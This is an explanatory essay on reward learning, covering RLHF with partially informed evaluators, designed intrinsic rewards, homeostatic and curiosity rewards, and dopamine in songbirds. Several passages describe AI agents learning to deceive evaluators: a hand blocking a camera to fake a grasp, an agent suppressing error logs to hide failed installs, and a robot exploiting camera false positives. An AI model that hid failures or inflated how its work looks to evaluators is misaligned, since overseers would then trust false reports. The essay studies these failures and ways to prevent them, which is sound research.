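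The experiment used the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early form of what is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. As DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the one that shows more progress towards the goal. These choices train a reward predictor, and the agent learns from the predictor's output. People gave feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. (Asking a trainer only some of the time raises problems of its own.)

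In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of it, which made the hand appear to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

The agent did not need any notion of a camera, or of a person to fool, to learn this. As it explored, some of its movements would have put the hand in front of the object. If people preferred clips of those movements, the reward predictor would learn to give such positions high reward, and the agent would repeat them. Covering an object is easier than holding it, so the agent would learn the false success faster than the real one. The predictor then applied the people's mistake to the vast majority of movements, which no one had watched.

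OpenAI's post says that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". The white lines worked because the researchers had noticed the problem and knew what the picture was missing, but the lines would not have helped with a mistake nobody had spotted.

### A theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when human evaluators have only partial observations. In its model, the agent sees the true state and the evaluator does not, which is the reverse of the parcel robot and its supervisor. For example, a language model might read web pages the user never sees, then receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its answer.

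Write $\vec{s}$ for the full sequence of states in an episode, $G(\vec{s})$ for its true return, and $\vec{o}$ for the observations that the evaluator receives. The evaluator has a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, the probability of each sequence of states given those observations, and uses it to estimate the return:

$$\hat{G}(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

When comparing two episodes, the evaluator usually chooses the one with the higher estimated return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the true states. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns how good each episode *looks* to the evaluator. The agent therefore maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average return as the evaluator estimates it, instead of $J$,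 the average true return.

The gap between the two has a simple form. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent's episodes, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then, for any policy $\pi$:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

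- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent looks better than the best policy, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the agent does worse than the best policy, and the evaluator underestimates it less. In effect, the agent gives up some real performance to make its good work visible.

The main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator, then the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation because the selected policy has a lower $J$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best one. The gap on the left must therefore be larger, which requires either more overestimation or less underestimation. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be negligible in some tasks.

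"Deception" here means that the agent causes false beliefs because doing so raises its reward, whether or not it intends to deceive.

### Hidden errors and unnecessary proof

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent runs the installation normally, the log records whether it succeeded. The agent can instead add a command that suppresses error messages. If CUDA then fails to install, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

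Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further amount, which is 1 in the case below. CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

| | Errors logged | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True return if CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
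| True return if CUDA fails | −4 | −5 |
| Evaluator's estimate if CUDA fails | −4 | −2 |
| True average return | 3.5 | 3 |
| Average return as the evaluator estimates it | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The estimate of −2 is halfway between −5, for a hidden failure, and 1, for stopping after the drivers. Hiding errors is the worse policy by half a point, but it looks a full point better to the evaluator. When Lang and colleagues trained an agent in this case with a simulated evaluator, it learned to hide errors.

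A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, but the suspicion has to be strong. If $p_H$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, and $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding one, the agent learns to hide errors whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

The evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a failure went unrecorded in a silent log if the penalty is 1, but only more than 50% sure if the penalty is 5.

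An evaluator's strong suspicion can also teach the agent a worse policy, a problem called overjustification. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure estimates that return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging returns −2.5 on average, which the evaluator estimates correctly. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the log will show that it hid nothing.

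In another example, an agent is supposed to install NumPy, a software library, and a successful installation normally produces no message. When the evaluator gave a silent success only a 10% probability, the agent produced a long log to prove that the installation had worked, even though the evaluator disliked reading long logs. When the evaluator gave it a 90% probability, the agent skipped NumPy and let the evaluator assume it was installed.

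These examples are deliberately small, and the evaluator's suspicion stays fixed. Real evaluators may become more suspicious after catching an agent in a deception. That would help against hidden errors, but as the CUDA example shows, it can also lead the agent to waste effort on looking honest. Lang and colleagues cite other work as detailed evidence that language models develop deceptive behaviour when human evaluators see only part of what happens or have limited time.

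### When feedback still reveals the true reward

In principle, an algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. If the evaluator chose a silent log over a recorded failure, the algorithm could infer which reward function would lead someone with those beliefs to make that choice. Lang and colleagues work out when this inference has only one useful answer.

They treat the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which converts the return of every sequence of states into the evaluator's estimate for every sequence of observations. A change $G'$ to the return function has no effect on the evaluator's choices if $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, since all the estimates stay the same. But the change must also be possible. Returns are sums of rewards for individual states, so some changes to the returns could not come from any reward function. Even with unlimited feedback, the algorithm can narrow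 the return function down only to

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, which does not affect the best policy, and $G'$ is any change that is possible and leaves every estimate the same. If the only such change is zero, the feedback reveals everything needed to find the best policy.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and it is worth 10 either way. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, rewards of 110 for success with suppression and −90 for success without it would lead to the same evaluator choices, because the average is still 10. An algorithm that settled on those rewards would teach the agent to suppress errors, even if it modeled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. The NumPy example passes the test because other comparisons determine the rewards of the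 states that the evaluator confuses.

Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four cases, two from each example. The corrected version of RLHF found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would leave the reward ambiguous there. They also prove that, without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

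The correction requires specifying the evaluator's beliefs, which is hard outside toy examples. Beliefs vary from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter for reward. They also suggest combining many easily obtained judgements based on partial information with a few more laborious ones based on full information, or letting evaluators question the agent about things they cannot see. The last suggestion depends on the agent answering truthfully, and how to ensure this is an unsolved problem.

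Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-specified beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor that searches the agent's whole record for deception, and use a separate verifier to check the monitor's claims. On three benchmarks, this reduced deception more than the methods they compared it with.

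*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a different use of a partly informed judge. The judge tries to identify which of two AI systems has better information by using background knowledge to assess which system's answer is plausible. The judge doesn't need to be certain of the correct answer. This approach may suit questions with competing answers better than a single robot's delivery, where there may be no second account to compare.

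### External trainers with and without the true state

A short program could have replaced the people who judged the simulated hand. The simulator held the positions of the fingers and the object, so the program could have checked whether the hand was holding anything. Christiano and colleagues used people because they were testing whether an agent could learn from human preferences without access to a reward function. Both the people and the program would have been external trainers, but only the program would have had the true state, so a trainer can be external without knowing the true state.

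A second person watching the same video could easily have made the same mistake about the hand, and averaging the two opinions would not have corrected it. Adding a camera to one side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

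## Rewards built in by evolution or design

The trainers described so far, whether people or programs, judge an agent while it learns. Most animals have no such trainer. A wild fox, for example, inherits a brain that produces a reward signal when the fox eats. Similarly, an engineer can install a robot's reward function before the robot starts work and not intervene afterward.

A built-in reward function has to suit situations that nobody has seen yet. Another reward function is often better than the obvious choice of rewarding exactly what the designer wants.

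### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, judge a reward function by how well an agent's life goes when it learns from that function. Their definition has four ingredients:

- $A$, an agent with a particular learning algorithm and all its limitations;
- $\mathcal{R}_A$, the set of reward functions that the agent could have;
- $P$, a probability distribution over the environments in which it might live;
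- $F$, a *fitness function*, which gives a score to the agent's whole life.

In nature, fitness corresponds to reproductive success. In an experiment it can be any score, such as the number of meals eaten. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right], \qquad E \sim P, \quad h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle$$

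To estimate this average for one reward function $r$, a researcher draws an environment $E$ at random, lets the agent learn there from $r$ for a lifetime, scores the resulting history $h$, and repeats this many times. The agent never receives $F$.

The search over reward functions contains a second search, the agent's own learning. The outer search picks up what holds in every environment, such as the fact that food comes in boxes, while the agent learns what is particular to its own environment, such as where the boxes are.

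The most direct way to turn fitness into reward is to reward the agent only for events that raise fitness. Singh and colleagues point out that this *fitness-based reward* is one of the candidate reward functions, so the optimal reward function can never do worse. They wanted to know whether the optimal function does better.

### The boxes experiment

They tested this on a simulated agent in a 6-by-6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide the grid into four areas. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which gives six possible layouts, and the layout stays the same throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat.

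A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. The rest of the time it is hungry.

The agent used Q-learning and could sense its location, its hunger, the state of both boxes and any food on its square. The candidate reward functions could depend on hunger and the boxes but not on location, so none could encode the route to a box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 candidates, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box states. They simulated lifetimes with each candidate in randomly chosen layouts, and tried several learning and exploration rates so that no candidate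 would perform poorly just because the rates did not suit it.

In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The best reward functions were these:

| What the agent senses | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
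| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both functions reward the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. Where food was always available, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. Where food came late, it received −0.01, which was still better than the −0.05 it received otherwise. An agent with this second reward function spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which looks like play and did not improve its fitness at the time.

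When food appeared at step 10,000, this agent already knew how to reach both boxes and open them. From then on, it ate at an almost constant rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening a box led to food, and it never caught up. Singh and colleagues plot this lead without giving a single figure for it, but they report that the differences between types of reward were significant at $p < 10^{-5}$.

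The best reward also changed what the agent eventually learned to do. The agent ran back and forth between the boxes, while an agent with fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running was better because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually takes fewer. Some other candidate rewards made open boxes so rewarding that the agent opened them even more often but did not stop to eat.

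The small negative values also encourage the agent to explore. It starts with estimates near zero for every action. If an ordinary step brings −0.05, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it has not, so it tries something new. A fitness-based reward that gave 1 for a meal and exactly 0 for everything else did not encourage exploration in this way and did far worse.

A companion experiment gave a similar result with water. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and much larger ones kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

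The researchers deliberately let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, so that a reward for handling them was possible. The search then found how much of that reward was useful, but it did not invent play by itself.

### Why a limited learner can need a different goal

An agent that could work out all the consequences of its actions would not need a reward for opening boxes, because it would know that opening them leads to food. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who fully understood the world would do best by caring only about how many descendants they had, but that without that understanding it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake.

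Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. Their simulated bird lived on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

The bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it planned three steps ahead and the worm was six steps away, no plan it considered contained any reward, so all its actions looked equally good and it moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently:

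$$r(s, a) = \beta_E\, \phi_E(s) + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s, a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s, a)$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in state $s$. The weights of the two parts are $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$. Before weighting, the bonus is 0 for an action the bird took in the same state one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took there ten steps ago. The bonus therefore leads the bird into corridors it has not visited lately.

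The bonus made no difference to a bird that did not plan, because such a bird acts at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which is enough to reach the worm from anywhere. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some of them a bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's own goal as its reward.

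In another experiment, the bird had unlimited planning depth but could not see the worm until it reached the same square. It also treated each observation as if it were the true state, so it did not keep track of which corridors it had already checked. These were the results, converted to worms per 10,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Designer's goal as reward | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
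| Designer's goal plus the bonus | 745 |
| Agent that tracked its belief about the worm | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for the designer's goal did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world predicted food wherever it had found food before, so it got stuck there instead of searching elsewhere. Adding the bonus made it search, even though its model was still wrong. The best weights were 0.989 for the bonus and 0.147 for eating. An agent that kept a proper belief did better still, but the simple built-in bonus closed much of the gap between that agent and the bird rewarded only for the designer's goal.

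*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls choosing an agent's built-in reward function the "optimal reward problem". The choice depends on the agent's weaknesses, so a reward function that suits a poor planner may be wrong for a better one. An engineer who upgrades a robot's planner may therefore have to choose its reward function again.

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it, because agents often collect the reward for intermediate steps without completing the task. This seems to conflict with the work described above, but Singh and colleagues accept it as good advice for people who write rewards by hand. Their own reward functions came from an extensive search that measured the final result of each candidate. Without such a search, a designer has little reason to trust a bonus for opening boxes.

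### Homeostatic reward

An animal needs to keep quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose within a narrow range, a process called *homeostasis*. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a bodily deficit creates a drive, such as hunger, and that reducing the drive reinforces the behaviour that reduced it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turns this idea into a reward function.

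Suppose that the body regulates $N$ quantities. At time $t$ they have the values $h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t}$, and their ideal values, or *set points*, are $h^*_1, \dots, h^*_N$. The drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|h^*_i - h_{i,t}\right|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive grows, and Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to match animal behaviour. Reward is the reduction in drive from one moment to the next:

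$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

A robot might regulate only its battery charge, measured from 0 to 10 with a set point of 8. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the square of the distance from 8. At a reading of 3, the drive is 25. If the robot charges to 5, the drive falls to 9 and the robot receives a reward of 16. Charging by the same amount from 6 to 8 reduces the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of only 4. Charging from 8 to 10 raises the drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4. The definition of reward therefore makes charging more valuable when the battery is low and gives the robot a reason to stop when it has enough, without a separate rule for either.

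Discounting turns out to be essential. If $\gamma = 1$, the rewards over a period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, since all the values in between cancel out. A robot that let its battery run almost flat and then recharged would earn exactly as much as one that kept it near 8. With $\gamma$ below 1, the sum can be rearranged as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

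The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so the only way to increase the total reward is to reduce the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalent result in continuous time, that the policy that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. They suggest this may be a reason animals discount future rewards at all.

Keramati and Gutkin's model also accounts for behaviour that prevents a deficit before it arises. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In simulations of the model, agents could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing.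 They learned to start it because it reduced the later deviation from normal temperature and so earned more reward.

These tests used simulated agents, so the program had exact values for their internal state. A real animal has to estimate how much a meal will benefit it, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that it does so from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In their model, animals overeat very palatable food because it tastes more nourishing than it is and so brings too much reward. A robot whose battery gauge jumped as soon as it touched the dock could likewise learn to touch the dock and leave before charging.

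### Reward for better prediction

Hull's drive-reduction theory does not explain everything that animals find rewarding. Singh and colleagues list findings that counted against it. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

Most of the evidence suggests that the reward for exploring is inborn. Hull's supporters could reply that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food, but children start to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. Learned rewards also lose their power when the thing they predict stops following, whereas the opportunity to explore remains rewarding.

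Schmidhuber's curiosity reward is for learning to predict better, and it needs no set point or assigned task. In a simple version, the reward is the drop in the agent's error at predicting some part of its experience, $r_t = e_{t-1} - e_t$, where $e_t$ is the error at time $t$. Like homeostatic reward, it rewards the agent for reducing a quantity, but this quantity measures the state of the agent's knowledge rather than its body.

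Suppose a robot is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, and it can look at a blank wall, watch random static on a screen, or play with a door handle. It gets no reward from the wall, which it already predicts perfectly, or from the static, which it predicts badly however much it practices. If its error about the door falls from 0.5 to 0.4, it gets a reward of 0.1. It will keep playing with the door until it has learned how the door works, and then stop.

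An outside observer could not easily supply this reward, because it depends on how the robot's predictions change. Barto and colleagues note that a reward function can take input from the agent's own memory or prediction mechanism, whereas an external trainer may see only the agent's outward behaviour.

Curiosity of this type would probably not have helped Sorg's bird for long. The bird would soon have learned the layout of the corridors, and each new worm appeared at a random position, so the bird's predictions would have stopped improving and the reward would have ended. The bonus for actions not taken recently never runs out, which suits an agent that must keep searching all its life.

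### Birds that judge their own song

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and later practises until he can reproduce it. No one rewards him for a good attempt. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, such a learner must somehow build an internal reward function from its idea of a good performance.

Researchers have looked for this evaluation in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In animals working for food or juice, these neurons fire more when the reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, asked whether these neurons respond the same way to the quality of a bird's song.

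The researchers chose one syllable of each bird's song. About 44% of the times the bird sang it, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over it, so that the bird heard what sounded like its own mistake. The researchers recorded 125 neurons in 26 birds, in a region of the midbrain called the ventral tegmental area. Seventeen of them responded to the errors. Their firing fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, their firing rose by 77% on average at the moment when the distortion would have occurred.

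To test whether the neurons were responding to the distortion itself, the researchers played the same distorted and clean songs to the birds when they were not singing. The 17 neurons did not distinguish between the two, so a sound counted as an error only when the bird was trying to sing something else.

In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a bird that has learned these odds should expect 0.51 from one syllable and 0.80 from the other. The difference between the outcome and the expectation can then be compared with the measured firing:

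| | Syllable distorted 49% of the time | Syllable distorted 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: outcome minus expectation | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Clean: change in firing | +67% | +22% |
| Distorted: outcome minus expectation | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Distorted: change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The responses to clean syllables fit the calculation well, but the responses to distorted ones hardly differ from one another, although the calculation predicts that they should. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that in experiments with food, dopamine neurons' responses also vary little with how far a reward falls short of expectation.

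The signal appears to go mainly where it is useful for singing. The researchers identified 14 neurons that connect to Area X, a brain region finches need to learn song, and 13 of them responded to errors. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* adds that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the region connect to the vocal system. Bursts of noise that drive a bird to change its syllables can also make it prefer the place where it hears them. Finches therefore seem to have several reward signals, each for a different kind of learning, whereas the standard theory uses a single number.

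The distorted syllables also show that a learner that judges its own performance cannot tell a mistake in the performance from a fault in what it perceives. The birds had sung these syllables normally, and only the sound that reached their ears was wrong. They still changed their song, raising a syllable's pitch when the researchers distorted only its low-pitched versions and lowering it when the researchers distorted only the high-pitched versions.

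That experiment used adult birds and artificial errors. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young males as they learned to sing. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old and then in isolation. From day 61 to day 100, the researchers recorded the birds' song and used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in Area X.

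The researchers scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 attempts. In the article as first published, dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The researchers also identified which changes in sound went with higher dopamine within blocks of 150 attempts, and the song tended to move in that direction over the next several hundred attempts.

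*Author correction: Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine mediated reinforcement*, later published in *Nature*, reports that a file conversion error had clipped 15.9% of the audio data and that the conclusions did not change when the researchers repeated all their analyses.

Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar result in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*. According to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025), they let young males practise at will in individual soundproof rooms. Learning required both dopamine and another messenger, acetylcholine, but only dopamine levels varied with the quality of the song.

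Neither study shows directly what standard the young birds were using. Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against each bird's final song, which they knew only afterwards. But they found that when a bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable, the attempts that contained the feature came with more dopamine. A correlation between dopamine and later song would not alone prove that dopamine causes the change, but in earlier experiments other researchers stimulated dopamine release in Area X whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird raised its pitch.

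Dopamine may also help birds maintain songs they already know, in addition to signaling how well each attempt went. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, a study of adult male birds, links this maintenance to dopamine at the boundaries of learned sequences.

### Who chose the standard?

One could reasonably object that all these agents still have an external trainer, but one that acted earlier. Singh and colleagues scored 54,000 reward functions by counting meals. An engineer chose the battery's set point, Schmidhuber chose the formula for curiosity, and the finch got its song from a tutor.

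The objection is correct about who specifies the reward function. No agent in this section invented its own standard from nothing, and an agent that tried would already need a standard for choosing among reward functions. Even the finch, which builds its standard from experience, inherits the tendency to treat an adult's song as something to copy.

But specifying a standard is different from judging each attempt. The tutor provides an example of good song and need not hear the pupil practise. Kasdin's birds improved over the weeks when the researchers recorded them, even though no tutor was with them. A robot with a built-in reward function can likewise learn without a supervisor present.

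To say that evolution chose an agent's reward function is a figure of speech. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), simulated agents inherit slightly altered copies of their parents' reward functions, learn from them, and die of hunger or old age. No central procedure selects which reward functions survive. An agent rewarded for something that does not feed it will starve, however much reward it collects. The true state of the world therefore affects which reward functions survive, but only over generations, which is too late to help the individual agent.

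A robot's designer can imitate this by trying many reward functions and keeping the one that gives the best real results. For the parcel robot, the designer would measure those results with the bin scanners during development. The chosen function will suit the conditions of the trial. If those conditions change, the robot will keep getting reward for whatever used to be useful, as an agent from the boxes experiment would if the boxes never contained food.

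## Judging reward from uncertain sensors

A robot with the right reward function can still reward itself at the wrong times. The agent in the boxes experiment always knew whether a box was open, but the parcel robot has to judge whether a parcel is in the right bin from a camera image that may be misleading. Its reward should be 1 if the parcel is there and 0 otherwise. The robot could assume the image is accurate, or it could estimate the probability that the parcel is in the right bin and make the reward proportional to that estimate.

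### Reward under a belief

The *reward under a belief*, $\rho(b, a)$, is the average reward over the possible states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Once the parcel robot's gripper has opened, this equals the robot's estimated probability that the parcel is in the bin, so an estimate of 70% gives a reward of 0.7.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent can't earn this reward through mere optimism if its models of the world and of its sensors are correct. When such a robot is 70% sure that the parcel is in the bin, it is right 70% of the time, so a reward of 0.7 is correct on average. The best policy based only on the agent's beliefs is then also the best policy for the original problem.

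The update rule itself shows why such an agent cannot gain by deluding itself. Write $b'_o$ for the belief that the agent would reach after observation $o$. Multiply each of these possible beliefs by the probability of the observation that leads to it, and add up the results:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, b'_o(s') = \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The observation function drops out because the probabilities of all the observations in any given state sum to 1. The right-hand side is the probability that the agent assigned to state $s'$ before it looked. Looking may raise or lower this belief, but on average leaves it unchanged. The robot can therefore expect more reward only by making a delivery more likely.

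Gathering information earns an agent no reward by itself, but it can help the agent collect more reward later. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent unsure of the state of its world cannot choose its actions well and tends to collect less reward later. A robot that finds out it has dropped a parcel, for example, can pick it up again.

But if the $T$ and $O$ in the robot's program differ from the actual ones in the warehouse, some action may raise the robot's belief every time without putting any more parcels in bins.

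### A placement that fools the camera

Suppose that the camera reports success on 90% of real successes and on 10% of failures. The robot lowers each parcel carefully into the bin, which works 80% of the time. Out of 100 careful placements, these are the numbers to expect:

| | Camera reports success | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in the bin | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Parcel not in the bin | 2 | 18 | 20 |
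| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real success given a report is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.97$$

Without a report, the probability of success is $0.08 / 0.26 \approx 0.31$. A robot that rewards itself according to its belief therefore receives 0.97 in the 74% of cases with a report and 0.31 in the other 26%. The average is 0.80, which equals the true success rate.

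If the robot instead received 1 for every report and 0 otherwise, its reward would average 0.74. That is slightly too low, but harmless as long as the robot has only one way of placing parcels.

Now suppose that the robot discovers another way, which is to leave the parcel on the rim. The camera reports success every time, and every time the parcel slides off a moment later. The raw camera reward for this placement is 1.0, so training on camera reports favours it over careful placement. (The robot has not touched the camera; deliberate interference with sensors is a further problem.)

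A belief helps only if it takes the robot's action into account. A robot that applies the 0.97 figure to every report, however it placed the parcel, still prefers the rim. But if its model includes the fact that rim placements never work, it starts with a zero probability of success for them, which no report can raise.

| Average reward for each attempt | Careful placement | Rim placement |
|---|---|---|
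| Ground truth | 0.80 | 0 |
| Raw camera reports | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Belief that ignores the action | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Belief that takes the action into account | 0.80 | 0 |

The action enters the belief update twice. $T(s, a, s')$ predicts how often a placement works, and $O(s', a, o)$ gives the camera's error rates after that placement. The robot needs both. Suppose that 5% of rim parcels fall into the bin, and that the camera reports success for all rim parcels, whether or not they fall in. A report then carries no information, so the belief should stay at 0.05. If the robot uses the correct 5% but the camera's usual error rates, a report raises its belief to 0.32. If it uses the correct error rates but the usual 80% success rate, its belief is 0.80, and it has no reason to prefer careful placement.

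Recalibrating the camera may not fix the problem if the robot still ignores its own action when it estimates reward. Suppose engineers attach the bin scanners for a week in which the robot uses both placements equally often and rim placements never work. They find that a report of success is right 41% of the time, and that 31% of parcels without a report are in the bin. Both figures are correct for the week as a whole, but a robot using them would estimate an average reward of 0.41 for rim placement and 0.39 for careful placement, so it would still prefer the rim. The preference would disappear only if rim placements made up about 62% of that week's attempts.

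Could the robot just take another picture? After a careful placement, this helps if the camera's mistakes in the two pictures are unrelated. Two pictures without a report lower the belief to 0.05, while one with a report and one without cancel out and return it to 0.80. For the rim, a second picture taken at once shows the same parcel in the same misleading position. A picture taken a minute later, when the parcel is on the floor, would be worth far more. (Where a task depends on several events in order, the robot also needs a belief about what has already happened.)

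### False positives and false negatives

Rewarding a parcel on the rim is a false positive. The camera also misses 8 of the 80 real deliveries, which are false negatives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, argued that false positives do much more damage. With false negatives, the agent can still learn from the successes that are rewarded, though it may learn more slowly or end up with a somewhat worse policy.

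They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to a target, flipping some of its rewards at random. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose. This may be partly because success is rare in such a task. If the hand is at the target in one step out of 100, a false positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for every true one, while a false negative rate of 10% removes only one true reward in ten.

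Lin and colleagues then designed a reward that was meant to have no false positives. The robot receives a picture of the goal and earns a positive reward only if its camera image matches that picture exactly. In practice no two images ever match, so the researchers relied on *goal relabelling*, which means changing the goal after the fact. For 45% of the training examples, they replaced the goal with the image recorded at the end of the movement, which made the movement a success. For another 45% they used a later image from the same attempt, and for the rest they kept the original goal. They also discarded examples whose value estimates were too high for a real failure, because these were probably missed successes.

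A robot trained in this way aims for the exact goal even when any nearby position would do, but the resulting delay is limited. If the nearest acceptable position is $t_1$ steps away and crossing the acceptable region takes at most $d$ steps, the robot needs at most $t_1 + d$ steps. With 20 steps to the region and 3 to cross it, the delay is at most 15%.

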